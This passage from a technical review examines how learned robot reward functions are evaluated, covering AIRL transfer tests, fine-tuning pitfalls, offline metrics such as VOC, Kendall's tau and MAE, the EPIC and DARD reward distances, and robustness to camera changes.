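| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards did about as well as policies trained on the ground truth, but new policies trained on the same rewards did very badly, even with the wall in its original position. The learning algorithm probably wasn't the cause, because it worked well in the same maze with the regression and preference rewards. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the AIRL rewards were reasonable along the original policies' paths but not in the places a new policy visits early in training.

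The researchers trained AIRL five times and kept the run with the highest ground-truth return, which should have favored AIRL. The nine policies show how much results vary between training runs on one frozen reward, but not how much results would vary if the researchers learned the reward again.

The later experiment's result also conflicts with the original paper, in which Fu and colleagues reported that AIRL with a state-only reward consistently trained policies to reach the goal after the wall moved. That experiment used a different implementation and reinforcement learning algorithm from the original, so it doesn't prove that AIRL rewards can never train a new policy in this maze. But it does show that AIRL can learn a good original policy along with a reward that fails to train a new one.

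Gleave and colleagues also built a reward by hand to show how a small error can ruin training. Their "Mirage" reward is identical to the ground truth except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and an expert is even less likely to, so the reward would look almost perfect on recordings of either. Policies trained on it averaged −30.4 in the original maze.

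### An ant with two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues' other transfer test changed the robot's body instead of moving a wall in its surroundings. They learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forward, shrank and disabled its two front legs, and then trained a new policy on the frozen reward.

Their method addresses a specific reason why a reward might be tied to one body. For any function Φ of the state, adding a "shaping" term to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged:

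$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The robot earns a bonus for moving to a state with a higher Φ but loses it by moving back, so it can't gain extra reward by looping through the same states. Since the best behavior is the same with or without the bonus, we can't tell from demonstrations whether a learned reward contains one.

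The bonus becomes harmful when the reward takes the robot's action as an input. Let T(s, a) be the state that the original ant reaches after action a. The learner may then arrive at

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s).$$

This reward has the original ant's physics built into it. If pushing with a front leg used to move the ant forward, the reward still pays for the push after the leg stops working. To avoid this, AIRL learns the sum

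$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s),$$

in which h absorbs the shaping. The researchers then discard h and train the new body on g, which depends only on the state. They prove that if the ground-truth reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a technical condition, a state-only reward that produces optimal behavior in one set of dynamics will do so in all of them. XIRL's reward also avoids this trap, because it has images but no actions as its input.

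The disabled ant scored a mean of 130.3 over five runs when trained on the state-only AIRL reward. A policy trained on the ground-truth reward scored 315.5. A policy copied from the healthy ant without retraining scored −58.8, and another inverse reinforcement learning method scored about −44. With the AIRL reward, the disabled ant learned to turn its body toward the direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant runs sideways.

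This is good evidence of transfer, because the new body needed a different way of moving and the new policy learned one. However, its score of 130.3 is only 41% of the ground-truth score, although Fu and colleagues describe their transfer results in general as optimal or near-optimal. The reward also received exact state information from the simulator, not images.

Later papers made the ant a standard test. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that its method scored close to the expert in all five trials. In *f-IRL* (2020), two other methods scored 141.1 and 145.5. That paper's AIRL and ground-truth scores are identical to those of Fu and colleagues, which suggests that they come from the earlier paper rather than from new runs. If so, the comparison mixes different reinforcement learning algorithms, and small differences between the scores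 mean little.

The *f-IRL* paper includes the test on familiar bodies that the maze results show is needed. New policies trained on its rewards reached between 82% and 102% of the expert's return on four unmodified robots, including the ant. The ant reward could therefore train a new policy on the ant's original body.

A reward that works on one altered ant may fail on another. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL rewards produced a mean score of 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg but −11.6 on an ant with legs twice the normal length. The long-legged ant may be harder to control, so each score should be compared with that of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward for the same body. The paper also reports those scores.

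### When a good reward fails

Gleave and colleagues point out that a retraining test can produce false negatives, because the learning algorithm may fail to optimize a good reward. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues raise the same objection in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), and both groups cite it as a reason to measure the distance between two rewards directly.

Poor exploration often causes a policy to fail. If a short stick never goes behind a block, the policy can't learn that pushing the block is rewarded, however accurate the reward is. Training a second policy on the ground-truth reward helps to detect this. If that policy also fails, the test doesn't show whether the learned reward is good. If it succeeds, that is evidence against the learned reward, although the learned reward may only be slower to learn from.

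Sapora and colleagues treat these as separate problems. A reward may lead to the right behavior eventually but give a beginner so little guidance that training takes far too long. Shaping can fix this without changing the best policy. In a deterministic environment, the ideal choice of Φ is V*(s), the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onward. The shaped reward then becomes

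$$r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

which measures how good an action is compared with the best one available. A robot with this reward could simply choose the highest-paying action at each step, without planning ahead. Nobody knows V* in advance for a realistic task, so Sapora and colleagues search for a useful shaping term by trial and error. Their results are a reason to publish whole learning curves and to extend training when a curve is still rising.

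Longer training can also expose faults in the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on repaired rewards in three simulated settings and got near-optimal results in all of them. But in one setting, a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran for substantially more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward. A retraining result therefore applies to a particular number of training steps, which researchers should always state.

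If the stick fails to sweep, researchers can also use the learned reward to score a recording of a stick that sweeps well, which can help separate a bad reward from bad training. If the failed policy scores higher than the recording, the reward ranks the wrong behavior first. If the recording scores higher, training missed a behavior that would have earned more reward, and a better algorithm might find it. The reward could still be flawed in that case, because some third behavior might score higher still.

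### When a bad reward passes

A reward can also pass this test despite serious faults. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The robot behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

Changing the robot's body can have this effect. For example, a reward might rank "three blocks in the zone" first, "an empty-handed robot in the zone" second and "two blocks in the zone" third. A long stick that can deliver all three blocks would pass the test, but a weaker robot that could deliver only two would learn to drive into the zone and leave the blocks behind. Each retraining result applies to the body that the researchers tested, and applying it to other bodies requires an argument about what those bodies can do.

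Easy tasks hide faults in the reward too. A long stick can sweep up all the blocks in one push, so a crude reward may be enough, as the results with ordinary photographic features suggested. Informative policy inputs can also hide faults, and X-MAGICAL's policies receive exact block positions. Training some policies on a deliberately poor reward, such as the robot's height in the image, is a useful precaution. If those policies also succeed, success on the task can't be used to tell good rewards from bad ones.

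### Starting from scratch or from a trained policy

A weak reward can also look good if the starting policy can already do much of the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) notes that learned-reward methods have typically trained policies from scratch or with a few demonstrations, but that more studies are now adapting large pretrained policies. Starting with a pretrained policy is useful on a real robot because thousands of random attempts would take too long and might break something.

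*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a pretrained policy can contribute to a robot's success. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. After an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data, the policies succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts on every task and outperformed earlier methods that learned from scratch. If fine-tuning such a policy with a learned reward produced a similar result, much of the success would be due to the pretrained policy.

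Fine-tuning also examines a smaller part of the reward. Training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy π₀. In the ideal case, the resulting policy π produces a complete run τ with probability

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Fine-tuning makes high-reward runs more common and low-reward runs rarer, but a run that the starting policy would never produce keeps a probability of zero. An error like Mirage could go unnoticed because the robot never goes near it. A policy that starts from scratch has no such protection, so the reward has to guide it through all the clumsy behavior of a beginner.

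However, fine-tuning has its own dangers. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer as the frozen reward. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. After 5,040 practice episodes, success had risen by 10.2 percentage points, averaged over five training runs, so the reward would pass a test that measured only success.

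But wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points. Five runs that used the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points, and their 1.6-point rise in wrong-drawer failures was too small to distinguish from zero. Both sets of runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and training budget, so the learned reward must have caused the difference. On a real Franka arm, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on task completion and 8.3% for the starting policy.

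The formula above explains how successes and wrong-drawer failures can both increase. Most of the starting policy's failures achieved very little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored well above them. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer didn't rank the wrong drawer above the right one. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict when a robot would learn to stack the wrong cube. They expected this in one of three arrangements, where wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%.

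These experiments test reward quality without holding out a robot body, but the same checks apply when the robot is new. The fine-tuned policy needs to be compared with one trained on the ground-truth reward from the same starting point, and the researchers should count different kinds of failure as well as successes.

Training from scratch is the stronger test of whether a reward contains enough information to teach the task, while fine-tuning is the better test of whether it can improve an existing policy. When fine-tuning on a new body, a competent starting policy may have learned from demonstrations on that body, even though the reward's training data didn't include it. The transfer test can still be fair if researchers credit the reward only with the improvement over the starting policy, not with the final success rate.

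### A normalized score

Raw results from different bodies are hard to compare, since some robots find the task easier. One solution is to place the learned reward's result on a scale between a baseline policy and a policy trained on the ground truth:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{J_{\text{learned}} - J_{\text{baseline}}}{J_{\text{ground truth}} - J_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

Each J is a policy's average result under the ground-truth reward. A score of 0 means that the policy trained on the learned reward did no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it did as well as the policy trained on the ground-truth reward. The formula was created for this reference and is not an established standard, but the comparisons it uses are familiar. For example, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares its results on altered ants with a random policy and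 a policy trained on the ground truth.

In an invented example of the sweeping task, a stick delivers 10% of the blocks when it moves at random, 90% after training on the ground-truth reward and 70% after training on the learned reward. Its normalized score is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. A gripper from the training videos delivers 5%, 80% and 65% under the same conditions, for a score of 60 / 75 = 0.80. The stick delivers more blocks than the gripper after training on the learned reward, but that reward worked slightly less well for the stick.

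For a fine-tuned policy, the baseline should be the starting policy. If a stick starts at 60%, reaches 70% with the learned reward and would have reached 80% with the ground-truth reward, its score is 0.5. With a random policy's 10% as the baseline, the score would be 0.86, mostly because of what the stick could do before training.

The choice of baseline also changes the score for the disabled ant. The AIRL reward scores 130.3 / 315.5, or 0.41, as a simple ratio of returns, but (130.3 + 58.8) / (315.5 + 58.8), or 0.51, when the baseline is the policy copied from the healthy ant. Researchers should therefore publish the three raw returns along with the score.

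The score becomes unreliable when the ground truth barely improves on the baseline. If the results were 10% for the baseline, 12% for the ground truth and 13% for the learned reward, the score would be 1.5, but a few lucky attempts could account for it. Even a reliable score above 1 may only mean that the learned reward was easier to learn from, as XIRL's was.

The score also misses any harm that the ground-truth measure leaves out. With the starting policy as the baseline, Robometer's result on the drawer task is 10.2 / 13.9, or 0.73. That looks respectable, but it doesn't reflect the extra wrong-drawer failures.

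## Can a reward be judged without training a policy?

The retraining test is slow. In X-MAGICAL, testing one reward on the gripper takes five training runs of 500,000 steps each, and on a real robot someone would also have to keep resetting the scene. Researchers therefore often judge a learned reward without training a policy. They may check the scores it gives to recorded attempts, or compare it directly with the ground-truth reward.

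### Three checks on recorded attempts

Mean absolute error (MAE) requires a progress label for every recording. If $r_i$ is the true progress of attempt i and $\hat r_i$ is the predicted progress, then over N attempts

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|.$$

Lee and colleagues chose a 1-to-5 grading scale after a simulated experiment in which learned rewards with five levels trained policies about as quickly as continuous ones. A learned reward that only distinguished success from failure did much worse. The mean absolute error (MAE) is hard to interpret without knowing how common each grade is among the attempts. If all five grades are equally common, a model that gives every attempt a 3 has an MAE of only 1.2.

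Value-order correlation (VOC) needs no progress labels, which makes it cheap to use on large collections of video. It is the correlation between the predicted rewards in a video and the order of its frames:

$$\text{VOC} = \text{corr}\big((\hat r_1, \dots, \hat r_T),\,(1, \dots, T)\big).$$

Papers calculate VOC differently. *TOPReward* (2026), which takes its reward from an off-the-shelf vision-language model, uses Spearman correlation. This depends only on whether later frames score higher. *Robometer* uses Pearson correlation, which also depends on how close the rise is to a straight line. If five frames score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.93. VOC figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

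Researchers usually calculate VOC on successful attempts only. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for example, leaves out failures and even successes that included a retry, and uses a separate measure for telling success from failure.

Kendall's tau can compare whole attempts. For every pair of attempts, the researchers check whether the reward ranks them in the right order. With n attempts, C correctly ordered pairs and D wrongly ordered pairs, the version in *Robometer* is

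$$\tau_a = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

That paper applies Kendall's tau to the final rewards of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator, so a reward that gives every attempt the same score has a tau of 0. *TOPReward* also reports Kendall's tau, but only on successful attempts, so its result doesn't show whether failures score lower than successes.

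### A reward that counts frames

Suppose a reward ignores the images and returns the frame number divided by the length of the video. A laboratory tests it on three hypothetical recordings of the stick. The stick spins in a corner in the first, delivers some of the blocks in the second, and delivers all of them in the third. A human judge scores the final progress as 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

The frame counter's reward rises steadily to 1 in every recording, so its VOC is 1 on both the successful video and the failed one. Its tau is 0 because all three attempts end with the same score. The table compares it with two other invented rewards, whose scores also rise steadily during the successful video.

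| Reward | Final score: failed | Final score: partial | Final score: successful | VOC on the successful video | Kendall's tau | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame counter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Half of true progress | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Misordered | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

VOC doesn't distinguish the three rewards. MAE shows that the frame counter is a bad reward here, but only because the set includes unsuccessful attempts. MAE also ranks the misordered reward, which is higher for spinning in a corner than for delivering some of the blocks, above the reward that returns half of the true progress, even though halving every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

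The frame counter would have a VOC of 1 on every body, including human hands, grippers and sticks, and from every camera position. A high VOC on a held-out body is therefore weak evidence of transfer if all the recordings are successes. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that tests based only on smooth, successful demonstrations can't separate progress from elapsed time.

Nobody would design such a reward on purpose, but common training labels encourage something like it. *Robometer* labels frame t of a successful demonstration as t/T, where T is the length of the video. *UR-VC* (2026), which proposes a way to correct labels of this kind, points out that they keep rising while a robot stalls or undoes its work. Over any H steps, the label rises by

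$$\frac{t+H}{T} - \frac{t}{T} = \frac{H}{T},$$

so every stretch of a demonstration earns the same credit, including a fumble.

Labels that count the time remaining have a related problem. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that a slow but correct robot has more time left than a fast one at the same stage of a task. This could matter a great deal with a new body, since the short stick in X-MAGICAL needs much more time than the long one.

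A reward that scores each image separately, as XIRL's does, can't use the number of frames so far to measure progress. It can still rely on something in the image that tends to change with time, such as the robot's height. It also has trouble distinguishing stages that look the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot moving several objects, where the first and second pick may look nearly identical. Adding earlier frames helps, but it also lets the model use elapsed time again.

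### High VOC, poor ranking

The gap between VOC and Kendall's tau also appears in real reward models. *Robometer* trained three versions of its model. The first learned only to predict progress in successful demonstrations. The second also learned to choose which of two videos better completed a task, but its training included no failed attempts. The third, the full version, included failed attempts in those comparisons.

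They tested these versions on recordings from scenes absent from the training data. They also trained another three on tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and tested them on unseen tasks from its LIBERO-90 suite.

| Training | VOC, new real scenes | Tau, new real scenes | VOC, LIBERO-90 | Tau, LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
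| Progress, comparisons and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

On the real scenes, VOC barely changed while tau doubled. (The paper's running text gives the full version's tau as 0.66 instead of 0.64.) The average gap in final reward between successes and failures also grew, from 0.08 to 0.32. On LIBERO-90, adding comparisons lowered VOC and raised tau, so which version a researcher would choose depends on the measure used.

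The same thing happened on RoboFAC, a dataset of robot failures and corrections. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, the general vision-language model on which Robometer is based, by training only a small number of added weights. The fine-tuned model reached a VOC of 0.701 but a tau of only 0.067. It could hardly tell success from failure, since its final rewards for successes were on average only 0.005 higher than those for failures. Robometer, without any fine-tuning on RoboFAC, had a much higher tau of 0.436, but VOC alone would have ranked it lower because its VOC was 0.652.

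*Robometer* calculates tau from final rewards, so a model could rank every attempt correctly and still give misleading rewards earlier in the attempt. Tau also depends on which failures are in the test, because an attempt that leaves the stick spinning in a corner is easier to rank below a success than one where the stick stops just short of the zone.

### Reversed, frozen and rewound clips

Researchers can detect a frame counter by editing videos so that time and progress no longer agree. Three edits are useful for the sweeping task:

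- **Reversed:** Play a successful video backward. The blocks leave the zone, so the reward should fall.
- **Frozen:** Stop the video halfway and repeat that frame until the end. The reward should stay level.
- **Rewound:** Play the video forward to frame 60, then backward to frame 30. The reward should rise, then fall to about its earlier value at frame 30.

A frame counter's reward would rise in all three.

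*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reversed clip. Its researchers calculate VOC on the normal video and a second correlation, VROC, on the reversed one, where falling predictions count as correct. They then combine the two:

$$\text{VOC-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{VOC} \cdot \text{VROC}}{\text{VOC} + \text{VROC}}.$$

The combined score works when both correlations are positive, but it is undefined for a frame counter, the reward it should catch. A frame counter has a VOC of 1 and a VROC of −1, so the denominator is zero. Reporting the two correlations separately is safer.

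These edits also become less informative once a model has trained on them. *Robometer* uses rewound clips as training data, with labels that fall as the video runs backward. It also cuts every training video to eight frames so the model can't use length as a sign of quality. Both are sensible precautions, but a model that has learned to recognize backward motion may still fail to detect when a real robot drops a block.

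*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with staged robot behavior as well as reverse playback. Its benchmark covers 35 two-armed tasks, 15 simulated and 20 real, and has 2,792 test recordings. For some of these, operators started from the same mistake and then ignored it, fixed it, or tried to fix it and failed. The robot makes corrective movements in the last two cases, so a model has to judge whether the correction worked. Other recordings contain repeated actions, so similar images appear at different stages.

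Models that scored well on forward progress often responded poorly to lost progress, and even the stronger models had difficulty recognizing a successful recovery. Liu and colleagues found that these weaknesses persisted when they changed the robot or, separately, the surroundings.

### Failures that look like progress

Even a reward that responds correctly to reversed video may fail to measure how well a robot does a task. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The robot moved the lid to the table but knocked it into the bowl on the way, and all three reward models examined still gave it high rewards. In another video, two of the models' rewards kept rising while nuts spilled outside a plate.

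The models and people each ranked pairs of real robot attempts at the same task. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but on 52% to 62% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. If there are no ties, an agreement rate A corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 2A − 1, so the tool-use results correspond to a tau of 0.04 to 0.24.

Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring method. Tian and colleagues ranked attempts by the sum of the predicted rewards over all frames. If the videos differed in length and the rewards were mostly positive, a long failure could outscore a quick success even when the model scored each frame sensibly.

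Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Failures are expensive and sometimes dangerous to record, and researchers who collect demonstrations for imitation learning often discard them. They therefore call on laboratories to release recordings of failed, clumsy and hazardous behavior. As evidence, they showed that adding examples of real failures to one model's prompt, without retraining it, moved its rankings closer to people's.

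The main alternative is to create examples of failure from successful attempts. Lee and colleagues cut successful videos short to create partial attempts, and pair videos with instructions for a different task. This takes much less work, but Tian and colleagues object that altered successes don't reproduce the ways a robot's own actions cause it to fail.

The ablations in *Robometer* suggest that manufactured comparisons can provide much of the improvement in tau, but don't replace recorded failures. On the new real scenes, manufactured comparisons alone raised tau by 0.23, and adding recorded failures raised it by another 0.10. On LIBERO-90, recorded failures contributed more, adding 0.18 to the 0.11 gained from manufactured comparisons.

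A test of transfer also needs imperfect attempts. Zhang and colleagues list four kinds of change that a robustness test should cover: new tasks, new viewpoints and scenes, new bodies, and attempts in which the robot fails, backtracks, retries or works in an unusual order. They consider the last the most demanding. They also recommend checking whether a model can recognize when an image doesn't contain enough evidence to judge progress, such as when a block is hidden. Testing the stick only on clean successes under the familiar overhead camera would cover only the change of body.

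### Measuring the distance between two rewards

With recordings, researchers can test a reward only on situations that somebody filmed. In a simulator, they can calculate the learned and ground-truth rewards for any transition, meaning a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Rewards with different values can lead to the same behavior, so subtracting one from the other isn't enough to compare them. Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if you can turn one into the other by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

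Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), gives equivalent rewards a distance of zero. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. The extra terms cancel any shaping. If m is the average value of Φ, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, γ²m − γΦ(s′) to the second, Φ(s) − γm to the third, and γm − γ²m to the fourth, which sum to zero.

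EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Calculating it requires no policy training, and a rough calculation for one simple task took 17 seconds.

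EPIC can reveal differences that the retraining test misses. Gleave and colleagues constructed two rewards for a small grid that favor the same route when every move works as intended. If the robot sometimes slips, one of them favors a detour away from a cliff. A retraining test without slipping would show no difference between them, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. This matters for new bodies because a less precise robot may slip where the original didn't.

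The researchers also proved a bound on how much a policy can lose. If R is the ground truth and $\hat R$ is the learned reward, the best policy for $\hat R$ falls short of the best policy for R by at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

K is large if the two policies often make transitions that are rare in the chosen set. The bound holds under any dynamics that meet this coverage condition, so in principle it applies to a new body with the same states and actions. In practice it is loose, because with γ = 0.99 it multiplies the distance by 1,600 before including K and the size of the reward.

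In PointMaze, EPIC distances agreed with the earlier retraining results. On transitions from random movement, the distance from the ground truth was 0.036 for the regression reward and 0.069 for the preference reward, both of which trained good policies. It was 0.57 and 0.78 for the two AIRL rewards, which did not. The distances were computed in the original maze, but they also predicted which rewards would train good policies in the maze with the moved wall.

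The distance measured for the hand-built Mirage reward depended heavily on the choice of transitions. It was 0.017 with random movement and 0.00005 with an expert's movement, because both rarely reach the one spot where the reward is wrong. With a mixture of the two, the distance rose to 0.397.

EPIC also has a problem specific to learned rewards. Because it draws S′ independently of s, it evaluates rewards on impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has never been trained on such transitions, so the values it gives them are arbitrary, yet they affect the EPIC distance.

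Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), restricts the comparison to physically plausible transitions. It uses a transition model T, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and replaces EPIC's standard form with

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

The model draws S′ from the states reachable from s, and S″ from those reachable from s′. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC. The final term can still involve a slightly unrealistic step from S′ to S″, since S″ is drawn to follow s′ and not S′, but both states are close to the original transition.

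Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD on a simulated arm that reaches for a target. Policies trained with a regression reward had an average return of 82.3, almost the same as the 82.4 for the ground-truth reward, while those trained with a preference reward averaged only 32.8. On transitions from random movement, EPIC gave the preference reward a smaller distance from the ground truth (0.165) than the regression reward (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preferences, but this small gap barely reflects how badly the preference reward did in training.

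DARD's advantage depends on the dynamics staying similar after training, but a new body changes them. Researchers could supply a transition model of the stick, but the DARD distance would then apply only to the stick, and the learned reward might be unreliable on the stick's movements. DARD also works poorly when neighboring transitions all have similar rewards, as with a reward based on the negative distance to a goal. XIRL's reward has that form. Wulfe and colleagues also left image-based tasks to future work.

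Both distances also require a ground-truth reward to compare against. Simulators provide one, but real robot setups rarely have one. For rewards learned from real video, checking their scores on recordings is therefore usually the only way to judge them without training a policy.

### Do offline scores predict what a robot learns?

The best evidence still comes from Lee and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy, measured by mean absolute error (MAE), and policy success on three tasks from the simulated Robomimic benchmark. Squaring the correlation gives 0.69, so accuracy accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in success.

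Lee and colleagues fine-tuned policies already trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, so the correlation might differ for policies trained from scratch.

*Robometer* trained policies from scratch on two LIBERO-90 tasks, with five random seeds each. Policies learned both tasks faster with the full reward model than with the two reduced versions, and the full model was two to four times as sample-efficient as a reward given only for success. *Robometer* used these tasks because the success-only reward eventually reached nearly 100% on them, which allowed a comparison of learning speed but excluded harder tasks. The full model also had the highest VOC and the highest tau of the three on LIBERO-90, so the result doesn't show which measure is the better predictor.

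Neither experiment changed the robot's body or the camera between reward learning and policy training. The moved wall in PointMaze comes closer because it changed what the robot's actions could achieve, but the robot was still the same point and the rewards used exact states instead of images. It is therefore still an inference that accurate scores on videos of a new body, or from a new camera, predict successful training there.

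## What happens to a learned reward when the camera moves?

X-MAGICAL has a fixed camera, so it can't be used to test what happens when the camera moves. Other researchers have rendered or filmed robot tasks from several camera positions and compared the rewards, but they have nearly always scored recorded video without training a policy on those rewards.

### Ways a camera can change

Suppose the sweeping reward was learned from a camera on a stand that looks down at the blocks at an angle. Moving the stand around the workspace changes the camera's azimuth, the compass direction from which it looks. Raising it changes the elevation, which is 0° at floor level and 90° directly overhead. A different lens can change the field of view, which is how wide an angle the image covers. A narrower field of view makes the blocks look larger and cuts off the edges of the scene. If the camera is instead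 mounted on the robot's wrist, it moves with the arm, so the background shifts constantly while the gripper stays in almost the same part of the image.

Some of these changes affect occlusion, which is when one object hides another. From a new azimuth or elevation, or from the wrist, the stick may cover a block that was visible before. Turning the camera on the spot or changing its lens can move things into or out of the frame, but it can't make the stick cover the block, because the line from the camera to the block stays the same.

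### Misread images and missing evidence

A reward may fail under a new camera because it misreads the image or because the image lacks the evidence, and these two causes need different tests. To test for misreading, researchers need to change the camera while keeping the evidence visible. They could turn it by a few degrees, or move it to a place from which a person can still tell how many blocks are in the zone. If the error rises, the reward is misreading the image.

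A test for missing evidence needs attempts that end differently but look the same from the new camera. No reward that uses only that image can score both correctly, however much training it has had. It is then useful to test whether adding a second camera fixes the problem and whether the reward can indicate uncertainty. An average error over many camera positions mixes errors caused by missing evidence with errors that more training might fix.

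Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rewarding DINO* that their reward model can give two different scenes the same score if the difference is hidden from the camera and the images are identical. They reduced this risk by using two cameras, one of them on the gripper. The model ranked more than 80% of image pairs correctly over a wide range of reward differences. But this figure comes from the best camera arrangement for each task, so it doesn't show how well the model would work with a badly placed camera.

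### Earlier work on viewpoints

The multi-view version of the Time-Contrastive Network, published in 2018, trained an image encoder using several cameras. The encoder was trained to give similar embeddings to images that two cameras took at the same moment, and different embeddings to images from different moments. Features that depend only on the viewpoint don't help with this, so the encoder has to use features that both cameras show. However, Tu and colleagues point out that two views can agree even if neither shows the evidence needed to judge progress.

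Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, trained policies from demonstrations filmed at a different angle. Their reward came from a classifier that learned to recognize expert behavior. Such a classifier can cheat by recognizing the expert's camera, so they added a second classifier that guessed which setting an image came from. They then trained the image features that both classifiers shared to minimize

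$$L_{\text{expert}} - \lambda L_{\text{setting}},$$

where the two terms are the classifiers' errors. The minus sign rewards features that make the setting hard to guess, and λ controls how strongly. When λ was too high, training destroyed information that the reward needed.

The researchers tested the method with cameras about 40° apart, and it learned reasonable policies for both moving a point to a target and reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm. On the point task, the final result changed roughly linearly with the angle between the cameras. The arm results were more erratic, and they don't isolate the effect of the camera because the arm's length and the target's color also changed. On a third task, balancing a pendulum, the method failed when the camera moved. The researchers explained that the features no longer contained enough information, so they changed only the pendulum's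 color instead.

Unlike the retraining test, this experiment kept updating the reward while the policy learned. It shows that a reward can adapt to a new camera during training, but it doesn't show that a reward will work with a new camera once its training is finished. In *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023), the learner could also choose from a finite set of viewpoints, some of which showed only part of the relevant information.

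### AnyviewMeter's test cameras

*AnyviewMeter*, by Tu and colleagues, provides the most detailed recent measurements. They adapted Robometer separately to four simulated tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark: picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking one cube on another and inserting a peg from the side. For each task, they used 420 recorded attempts for training, 60 for validation and 120 for testing. They kept all views of an attempt in the same group, so the model could not train on a test attempt filmed from another angle.

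The training cameras covered azimuths up to 90° on either side and elevations from 5° to 50°. Of the 17 test cameras, four were within the training azimuths, eight were between 1° and 61° outside them (four "edge" and four "far" cameras), four had a narrower field of view, and one was a fixed reference camera.

The simplest adaptation was ordinary fine-tuning on images, with no information about the camera. The table gives its mean absolute error with a single camera, on a progress scale from 0 to 1.

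| Task | Training azimuths | Edge azimuths | Far azimuths | Narrower field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up cube | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.117 |
| Push cube | 0.074 | 0.097 | 0.163 | 0.074 |
| Stack cubes | 0.140 | 0.153 | 0.135 | 0.141 |
| Insert peg | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.052 |

The effect of moving the camera depended heavily on the task. When the camera moved from the training azimuths to the far ones, the error more than doubled for pushing and nearly doubled for the peg task, but fell slightly for lifting the cube and for stacking. A laboratory that tested only cube lifting could wrongly conclude that azimuth doesn't matter. Even at the far azimuths, the fine-tuned models had lower errors than the original Robometer on all four tasks.

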